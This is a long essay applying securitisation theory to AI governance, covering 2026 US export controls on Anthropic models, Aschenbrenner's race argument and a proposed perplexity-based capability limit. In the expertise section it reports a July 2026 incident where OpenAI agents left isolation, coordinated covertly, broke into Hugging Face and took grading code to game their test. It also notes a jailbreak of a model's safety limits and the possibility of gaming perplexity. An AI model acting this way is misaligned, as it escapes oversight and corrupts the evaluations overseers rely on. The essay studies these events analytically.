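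SB 1047 got further because its demands were more modest. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He accepted much of the warning, agreeing that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss dangerous smaller ones and give the public false confidence. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Even if SB 1047 had become law, it would have been riskification, since a legislature would have adopted precautions after an open debate, so its defeat is weak evidence about whether AI can be securitised.

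In the EU, the request was for less regulation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Supporters of the delay cited missing technical standards and the cost to European firms. EU lawmakers weighed safety against other goods and chose to wait, as in ordinary policymaking. Their decision reveals little about their view of extinction, because the postponed duties mostly concern discrimination, product safety and fundamental rights.

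### June 2026: an emergency or a stretched law?

The United States came closest to exceptional action. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), instructed several agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. It also created a "voluntary framework" for companies to share their most capable models with the government before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing".

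Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), cyber defenders in partner countries.

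The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the company's Fable model was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safety limits and that the result amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and export controls were the last resort. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known of them before the release, and that other public models could find them too.

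The argument that this was a completed securitisation begins with that claim about a weapon. Officials named a danger to the country and, without warning, used a confidential letter to remove a product from the world market. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The action also contradicted the policy Trump had signed less than two weeks before.

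The letter affected other companies as well. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the outcome as effectively a licensing system, in which the government decides which models may be released, when, and who sees them first. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, points out that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers because the administration has not published it.

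The rival reading is that officials stretched an ordinary law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, without public consultation, and the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A company could challenge the order in court, and one customer sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, following what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a review of the national security concerns. This supports the rival reading, because emergency rule does not usually end so quickly through a licensing review.

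Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible", but the letter's text made it look weaker. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere and did not explain what those uses were. A person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so it is doubtful that the model has been "released" to that person. The department could argue that rivals can copy a model by collecting enormous numbers of its replies, but under its own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

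In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered them. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without a statute to support it. The officials who acted in June therefore lacked a formal mandate like the one Tony Blair obtained from Parliament before the invasion of Iraq.

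The evidence favours calling the June controls a national securitising move that officials acted on before any wider audience had accepted it. The controls stretched the law so far that a court might well have found them unlawful. But Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon described a serious danger, not a threat to the existence of the United States, and the political coalition behind the policy soon divided. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks himself warned in late June that restricting access to American models would undermine the president's strategy for winning the AI race. He had defended the action against one company but objected when it began to look like a general policy.

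The theory has trouble with this case because the department was both the speaker and the audience whose agreement mattered. It needed nobody else's consent to send the letter. The Paris School fits what followed better, since companies now show their models to officials and wait for an answer, and that can become routine without anyone announcing an emergency.

The companies' behaviour is difficult to read as acceptance, because Anthropic obeyed an order it disputed and OpenAI agreed to a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Yet days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. He accepted the need for such a power, but not the way the government used it.

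### The nation did the justifying

The US government justified the June measures on grounds of national security rather than human extinction. The executive order contained the phrase "threats to our country", the tests it required concerned cyber attacks, and both legal provisions in the Commerce letter deal with national security. The White House also issued a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted.

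Those who wanted to release the models could say they were protecting the United States, as could those who wanted to restrict them. Trump had delayed the executive order because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Sacks's later objection was also based on the rivalry with China.

Other motives may have mattered too. Anthropic was already challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some observers saw the controls as an escalation of that dispute, while others blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The published record does not show whether the security justification was sincere,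 a cover for something else, or both.

Warnings about extinction may have prepared officials to take AI more seriously, but nobody has shown that they did. The public's priorities fit the national justification better than they fit warnings about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

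### Are abstract threats easier to securitise?

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts which kinds of AI are easiest to turn into security matters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Max calls commercial systems "low-AGI" and systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes "high-AGI". Max expects people who use commercial AI every day to resist claims that it threatens civilisation, because they know its limits and benefits. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival state's secret systems, so fewer can contradict an alarming account of them.

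The pause letter fits this prediction. Its signatories made an abstract claim about a technology that many people had just begun to use, and the companies that knew the technology best ignored them. But those companies also had a lot of money at stake and would probably have refused to pause in any case.

The events of June 2026 fit less well. Fable 5 was a consumer product, and officials turned it into a controlled security asset in one afternoon. They based their case on a specific demonstration rather than an abstract picture of an adversary. The quick reversal does not clearly show the resistance Max expected, because Sacks objected on the basis of the race with China, itself an abstract strategic argument, rather than anyone's everyday experience of the model.

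Max accepts that commercial AI can become a security matter if its capabilities approach a decisive military advantage, if the state makes information about it secret, or if geopolitical rivalry makes people receptive. The rivalry was present in June, the tests were classified, and the models' cyber abilities could arguably meet the first condition. These exceptions keep the prediction consistent with events, but they also make it hard to say what would count against it.

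Abstract threats also have no obvious advantage with the public. Americans in the message test responded most to jobs and children, which they know from their own lives. That result is evidence against extending Max's prediction to voters, though it does not refute Max, who was mainly concerned with how elites describe rival states. All four cases also concern commercial AI or its regulation. A proper test would compare attempts to securitise a consumer model and a classified military system before the same audience, but the military system's secrecy would make this difficult.

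## Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement spoke for humanity, while the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 spoke for the United States. Only the officials obtained anything close to an exceptional measure. Some scholars of securitisation think that appeals to the nation usually prevail over appeals to humanity, and that this leaves everyone in more danger.

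### Why the state usually comes first

In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) used "macrosecuritisation" to describe security claims on behalf of something larger than a state. Until then the Copenhagen School had concentrated on the "middle level" of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole, where states and similar groups regard one another as friends or enemies.

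When a macrosecuritisation succeeds, governments begin to understand their smaller conflicts as parts of a larger one. During the Cold War, for example, a civil war in a distant country could become a front in the struggle between communism and the West, and rivals within the same bloc had a reason to restrain their quarrels.

Macrosecuritisation can also aim to protect something smaller than humanity. Liberals and communists both believed their system would benefit everyone, but in practice each side defended one group of states against another. This kind can look almost identical to national securitisation. The same is true of American writers on AI who want to protect the "free world", which is larger than the United States but excludes China.

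Buzan and Wæver give two reasons why securitisation has been most common at the middle level, between the individual and the whole system. States can easily present one another as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the whole system. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a related point from the same article, that states and civilisations are more durable referent objects than humanity. This is probably because each faces a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no such "other", so anyone who wants to unite it against AI has to present the technology itself as one.

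The lack of an audience is also a practical problem. An American president who warns about China can ask Congress for money and powers, but a scientist who warns about human extinction has no equivalent body to address and must persuade several governments that distrust one another.

### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. He finished his doctoral dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto and died in 2023, before he could turn it into a book. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, writes that Sears examined why the great powers agreed that some issues were existential threats requiring extraordinary action but did not agree about others.

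Sears compared ten issues. Four were at least partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. The other six were international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

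He called the bad outcome "macrosecuritisation failure". By his definition, it happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that offers hope of survival, but states fail to do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

Sears argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can act for humanity. In each case he found two competing accounts of what needed protection. One held that humanity was in danger and states must restrain themselves together, and the other that the nation was in danger and must gain power over its rivals. The great powers have room to agree when the first account prevails, but when the second does, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

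Sears named three conditions that influence which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the strength and interests of domestic groups that try to persuade the government, and what political leaders believe about the threat. A rising rival, a powerful military lobby and a leader who worries mostly about foreign enemies would all favour the national account.

Sears also defined great powers in an unusual way, as states whose own capabilities could threaten the existence of humanity. He assessed eight leading states against nuclear war, climate change and AI, and concluded that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. By this definition, an agreement on AI without the United States or China would lack the states that matter most, however many others signed it.

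### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946

Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The atomic case is useful because the account centred on humanity briefly had influential supporters. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some wanted a world government. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations, telling the delegates that they had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Baruch represented the only country that had the bomb, but he made this securitising move on behalf of humanity.

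The plan failed, and all three of Sears's conditions worked against it. The distribution of power was a large obstacle, because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. In the United States, most of the physicists who campaigned for international control began after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. By then they had lost much of their access, and officials who saw the bomb as a national asset outmanoeuvred them. The leaders were also unconvinced. According to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about recent research on the case, President Harry Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

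*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why the failure lasted. When the bomb was new, governments could have controlled it fairly easily, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most people recognised the danger, too many institutions depended on the weapons. Social scientists call this the Collingridge dilemma. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but the eventual one far worse, so each government can hope that the catastrophe will not come during its own term. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In the polls on AI, many people likewise say they are worried but do not treat it as a priority.

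If alignment, which means making AI act as people intend, is a slow process that nobody ever quite finishes, companies may face a small risk at every step and accept it each time for profit. Many people instead think of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, as a danger that humanity has to get through only once, and that ends if developers succeed in aligning it.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov also studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and climate talks between 1987 and 1992. They argue that policy makers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats. Presumably a threat that seems permanent loses the urgency a security claim needs, since nobody has to deal with it by a particular date.

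Sears examines only ten cases, and some of the classifications are open to dispute. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests that anti-ballistic missile control, which is not among the ten, was an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. A government that already fears its rival will probably both talk about national security and refuse to disarm. In that case the rivalry causes both, and changing the language would achieve little. Sears's first condition suggests that he thought rivalry explained at least some of the talk. The atomic case fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that talk of national security caused the failure to disarm.

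### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

The question of whether words create rivalries became a practical one for people who worry about AI when Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay "Situational Awareness" in 2024. He argued that AI would soon do the work of AI researchers and would then improve itself much faster than people could improve it, in an "intelligence explosion" that would end in superintelligence.

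Leopold Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. He expected China to understand this and try to catch up. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the weights of an AI system able to do AI research, just before the intelligence explosion. He therefore expected the US government to take charge of the work in a national programme, which he called "the Project".

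Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly for safety. He wrote that the difference between a lead of one or two years and a lead of one or two months "will really matter for navigating the perils of superintelligence". The longer lead would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment research during the intelligence explosion, or build defences against new weapons of mass destruction. If the lead were only a few weeks, a rival could overtake anyone who stopped to check that the systems were safe. He was confident that researchers could solve alignment with the extra time.

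Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism". It held that superintelligence was a matter of national security, and that the United States had to stay ahead and avoid mishandling the technology. On this view, the rivalry with China exists whatever Americans say about it. If they stopped mentioning the race, China would not slow down, and the United States might only end up less prepared.

### Did the essay help to create the race?

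Critics who draw on Sears replied that Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the race he claimed to describe. Their argument has five premises.

1. People decide whether to treat advanced AI as a threat to a nation or to humanity. The technology does not settle the question for them.
2. Aschenbrenner treats it mainly as a matter of national survival. His essay contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity.
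3. In Sears's cases, states failed to deal with threats to humanity when the national account prevailed, and they often made the threats worse.
4. Experts can influence which account prevails. Scientists had some success in presenting the ozone hole and nuclear winter as dangers to everyone. Aschenbrenner himself compares his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who helped to bring nuclear weapons into existence.
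5. Calling a race inevitable makes it more likely, because each government that believes the claim has a reason to start racing.

They conclude that the essay makes the danger from AI harder to control.

Aschenbrenner's own cost estimates give the fifth premise some support. If superintelligence requires more money than companies can raise, somebody has to persuade a government to pay for it. Without a security argument, the government might refuse and the technology might arrive much later. States would then lose less from a pause than people assume, since they would be giving up something they had not yet decided to fund.

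The critics also doubt that a government would use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. A government that believes its survival depends on winning may be unable to stop for six months, even when it is far ahead, because it would first have to desecuritise the race, or stop treating it as a matter of survival.

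The race to superintelligence also risks war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming would have a motive to attack first, and Aschenbrenner expects China to see it coming. The critics think the same fear could make an agreement attractive, because neither side can be sure of winning the race and neither has the weapon yet, unlike in 1946, when the United States already had the atomic bomb.

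These are serious arguments, but the third premise proves less than it appears to. Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure already includes the failure to reduce the danger, so it is partly circular to argue that national talk leads to macrosecuritisation failure and that this failure is dangerous. The argument needs historical evidence that states did less about a danger because the national account won. A case in which a state reduced a danger for selfish reasons would count against that claim, even if nobody had successfully spoken for humanity.

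The critics do not show that any alternative would work. They complain, fairly, that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause as "clearly not the way" without examining it, but they do not explain how the United States and China could agree on a pause and check that each was keeping to it. They argue that there might be enough time because governments took only about a year to draft and negotiate the Baruch Plan, but that plan failed. Some people who shared their fear of AI decided that national security officials were the only group with enough influence to bring about drastic action.

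The critics replied that governments can use technical standards, model testing and legal duties without securitising AI, and that a national race would endanger these measures too. This answers the claim that racing is the only option, but leaves open whether ordinary measures would be strong enough for a danger as large as both sides describe.

Much of the dispute depends on how hard alignment is, which securitisation theory cannot settle. If researchers can solve it in months, a lead of a year or two over an authoritarian rival is enough, and defeat by that rival may be the greater danger. If they need decades, no plausible lead is long enough and only joint restraint would help.

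There is little evidence of how much influence the essay had. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that in the same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development. The proposal looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's Project, but a commission whose job is to watch China might have made it anyway. Another American commission had described AI as a contest with China as early as 2019. Aschenbrenner probably gave an existing story more detail and more readers, and is much less likely to have created the race.

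### When national measures protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a middle position. They use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative links from national to global security. The link is positive when governments share a definition of the threat and negative when they define each other as the threat.

Suppose the US government fears that terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon. It might require American companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It would do this to protect Americans, but these measures would also make an attack on Brazil or China less likely. Most governments likewise do not want private groups to acquire the means of mass violence.

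A measure aimed at a rival country can protect that country's people too. If the government makes AI companies guard their models' weights so that China cannot copy them, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. Fewer dangerous models then spread around the world, even though the two governments remain opponents.

The history of biological weapons gives this view some support. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons, and only later negotiated the convention. The United States ended its programme to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think that national action can be a first step towards a global agreement. It is also easier, since a government can use its own agencies before it has persuaded anyone else.

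Sears counts biological weapons among the successes. If national calculations helped to produce that success, the national account does not always defeat the global one, which is awkward for Aschenbrenner's critics. But the Soviet programme that Belfield mentions shows how little one country's restraint can achieve when another secretly takes advantage of it.

Other national measures do encourage a race between states. A government that expects AI to bring military superiority is likely to militarise it, spend more on it and take less care. In the worst case, a state that thought a rival was about to build a transformative AI system might attack the rival's data centres first.

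Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity matters less than how a government describes the threat and responds to it. If officials mainly fear what AI could do, such as helping with cyber attacks or escaping human control, a selfish policy may protect everyone. If they mainly fear that another country will get AI first, the policy will probably make agreement harder. The June 2026 export controls reflected both fears to some extent, since officials cited a dangerous capability but aimed the ban at foreigners.

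This position explains more of the evidence than either side of the argument over "Situational Awareness", although most of its AI examples are hypothetical. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a measure will protect humanity or the nation. Guarding model weights keeps them away from terrorists, but it also protects the lead that a country may want to use for racing. A rival that cannot copy a model may also spend more on building its own.

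Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reaches a related conclusion about nuclear weapons, arguing that states should put the survival of humanity above deterrence but will do so only if they come to see it as their own national interest. They have good reason to see it that way, since a nuclear winter could destroy the states that deterrence is supposed to protect. Lewis-Jones thinks they refuse partly because nuclear weapons have become part of how they see themselves. If governments came to see leadership in AI the same way, proof that a race endangered their own citizens might not stop them.

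### Who may speak for humanity?

Even if every great power agreed to put humanity first, somebody would have to decide what humanity needed. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise this problem in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, who had proposed "existential security" as a policy framework with humanity as its referent object. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt this because Wæver took that logic from how states had spoken about national security since the Second World War. Applying it to the whole planet may also bring in ideas of enemies and exceptional powers, although no world state exists to hold those powers or answer for their use.

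Hobson and Corry also object to the word "humanity", because it suggests a single group with a single interest. People differ greatly in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how exposed they are to them. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilisation often decided that others did not fully belong to it, and used violence against them. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and that a "global security elite" would put it into practice.

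The mixing of risk with threat adds to Hobson and Corry's concern. Risks never quite disappear, so exceptional measures against them could become permanent. They point to Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic example.

A global pause on AI might protect everyone from a dangerous system, but it could also preserve the advantage of the countries and companies that already had powerful models. A poor country that hoped to use better AI in its hospitals would have good reason to want a say in the terms.

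In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts, Sears had already said his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" He thought different communities might put different threats first and imagine different responses, so a global priority would require a truly global discussion.

The objection applies more to people who want to decide for humanity than to people who want to warn it. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, and a warning about it can be true whoever gives it. Remedies are different, because the people who choose them may leave others to bear the burden. Hobson and Corry describe a danger, but they give no case in which an elite has used AI to take emergency powers in humanity's name. They give good reasons to examine anyone who claims to speak for humanity, but no evidence that such people are generally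 insincere.

### Three appeals in November 2026

Three international appeals in one month show who was making that claim by late 2026. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

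Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

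Guterres has the best claim to speak for humanity, since nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but he cannot make a government or a company obey him. Burnham leads a government and can raise the subject with the United States and China at the G20, where most countries have no seat of their own. The companies that signed in Paris have the most direct control over AI systems, but nobody elected them, and they were making promises about their own conduct.

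The membership of the Paris Call gives some support to Hobson and Corry's fear of an elite, because a few governments and companies were setting terms for a technology that affects everyone. The measures they agreed to do not support it, because testing and incident alerts are riskification at most, and the signatories did not claim emergency powers. Burnham came closer to the language of threat when he warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. But he proposed ordinary remedies and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

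Sears would have looked first at the great powers, and none of the three he identified is known to have signed in Paris. This is consistent with his theory but tests it only weakly, because a government can refuse to sign for many reasons, such as disliking the wording, the host or the presence of companies.

Talk about humanity does not prove agreement either. Chinese leaders often speak of "a community of a shared future for humankind" and call for the abolition of nuclear weapons, but they do not usually present those weapons as a threat to human existence. Guterres's deadline and Britain's G20 presidency both fall in 2027, when it should become clearer whether the United States and China will accept any common limits on AI, and whether poorer countries will help write them.

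## How technical expertise decides who may speak

Someone has to define what any shared limit on AI measures and decide when a system has reached it. That work tends to fall to computer scientists, which gives them influence over which questions other people may raise. Security scholars described this pattern in the cyber security debate more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

### The precedent of cyber security

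Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three ways of speaking that helped turn computer faults into a matter of national security: hypersecuritisation, everyday security practices and technification.

Buzan had used "hypersecuritisation" for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition, because anyone who calls a threat exaggerated claims to know its real size. They kept the word for unprecedented scenarios in which one failure rapidly causes many others across a whole society. In a 1996 exercise, for example, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, imagined Russians looting Western banks by computer, viruses crashing planes and trains, and power failures at airbases.

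People who warned about nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but those who warned about cyber war had no such event, so they compared the threat to an earlier attack and spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Critics could easily accuse them of exaggerating, but nobody could prove that the disaster would not happen, and its supposed size made ignoring it look reckless.

Everyday security practices connect these scenarios to ordinary life. Someone who has lost money to card fraud will find the looting of banks easier to believe. Officials also use such experiences to recruit people as partners in security. They treat the same people as a danger, because a hacker can use a careless owner's computer to attack others. The US government's 2003 cyber strategy told Americans to secure their own part of the network, and FBI officials suggested licensing computer owners.

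Technification leaves an issue to technical experts alone and makes it look politically neutral. In *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, Lacy and Prince use Hansen and Nissenbaum's phrase "a double move out of the political realm" to describe securitisation and technification together. Once officials have securitised and technified an issue, it seems too urgent and too difficult for ordinary debate.

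Hansen and Nissenbaum's main case is Estonia. In spring 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Many members of the Russian minority saw this as a threat to their standing in the country. Police arrested 1,300 people during the protests, and one person died. Attackers then overloaded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defence minister called this "a national security situation", and another official called it a kind of terrorism. Estonia could not prove that the Russian state was responsible. NATO did not treat the events as a military attack, but it sent specialists and later adopted a policy on cyber defence.

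The grievances of the Russian minority dropped out of the government's account in the international press. Computer experts had to protect the systems and trace the attackers, but their findings could not settle whether the memorial should have stayed where it was. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore warn against mistaking technification for desecuritisation, because desecuritisation would have reopened the argument about the memorial.

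The debate about AI has similar features. Warnings of a sudden AI takeover describe a rapid disaster with no precedent, and the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement compared the risk to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Everyday experience makes such warnings more believable. Someone whose mother received a call from a cloned voice may find it easier to imagine AI deceiving a whole electorate. The same person could also weaken security, for example by giving an AI agent access to an employer's files.

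### An argument for leaving AI to specialists

Few people state the case for technifying AI in full, but it would go roughly like this:

1. The worst dangers from AI are hypothetical and very complex.
2. Only technical specialists can judge dangers of that kind.
3. The specialists' judgement is politically neutral.
4. Everyone else should therefore defer to them about what to do.

The claim that the dangers are hypothetical has become harder to defend. Lacy and Prince made this point about cyber security because, after Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote, hackers had attacked Ukrainian power grids and robbed Bangladesh's central bank. An incident involving AI followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

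METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. According to an OpenAI statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

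The July break-in showed that a developer can lose control of a large group of agents, though human extinction remains hypothetical. An actual event also lets more people speak with authority. Before July, anyone who discussed such a break-in had to rely on forecasts, which mostly come from specialists. Afterwards there was a victim, an investigation and, from 16 November, a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times reported that California was suing OpenAI on the grounds that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can hear experts on how the agents got out, but it will decide by legal standards whether OpenAI took enough care.

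Hansen and Nissenbaum worry that technification can make people take an exaggerated threat seriously. Lacy and Prince add that it can also make people overlook a real one, and the incident supports this worry too. They use the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "organised irresponsibility" for an arrangement in which officials, managers and researchers settle among themselves what counts as safe. Somebody at OpenAI presumably thought the agents' isolation would hold, and outsiders had little chance to question that judgement before the isolation failed.

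### When specialists disagree

The case for deferring to specialists is still strong. We rely on engineers to judge whether a bridge will carry a lorry. A member of the public watching the July test would probably have noticed nothing, and it took trained investigators to work out how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. AI also changes within months, so legislatures have little time to learn from their mistakes. If some mistakes would be irreversible, the people most likely to foresee them should have a special place in the discussion.

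AI researchers' warnings can give people a good reason to listen to them and also a reason to doubt how much they know. The 2023 pause letter said that AI companies were building systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". If that was right, the creators could not fully judge the danger either.

Specialists also disagree, especially about the worst outcomes. Their disagreement does not make anyone else a better judge, but somebody still has to choose which specialists to believe. A politician who leaves that choice to the specialists must first decide who counts as a specialist.

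Open disagreement among scientists makes AI harder to technify than cyber security was. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast computer experts, whom the public mostly saw as objective, with environmental scientists, whose evidence people had contested so often that the public saw some of them as political. The AI debate of 2026 looks more like the environmental one. Well-known scientists contradict each other in newspapers, so readers at least know that there is something to decide.

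### A limit measured in perplexity

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 is a good test of whether technical judgement can be neutral. The Next Web reported that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

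Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of one, and at every point gives a probability to each possible next piece. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

Here N is the number of pieces, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were always choosing among 20 equally likely options. If it raises those probabilities to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5. A lower score therefore means better prediction.

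Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that researchers can calculate without judging whether an answer is good. They can also ask people to predict the same text for comparison.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

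These objections make sense given how companies build models. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This second stage can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it much better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could therefore leave its model's perplexity alone and spend its money on reinforcement learning. It might also deliberately make the model worse at predicting the test passages while preserving its other skills.

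Kaplan's reply supports the case for expertise, because few people outside the field would have seen these problems. It also weakens the claim of neutrality. The warning about reinforcement learning is partly a prediction about how companies would behave under a rule, and a lawyer or an economist could help assess that prediction. Pachocki and Kaplan may both be sincere, but they are not disinterested, because they work for companies that the rule would bind.

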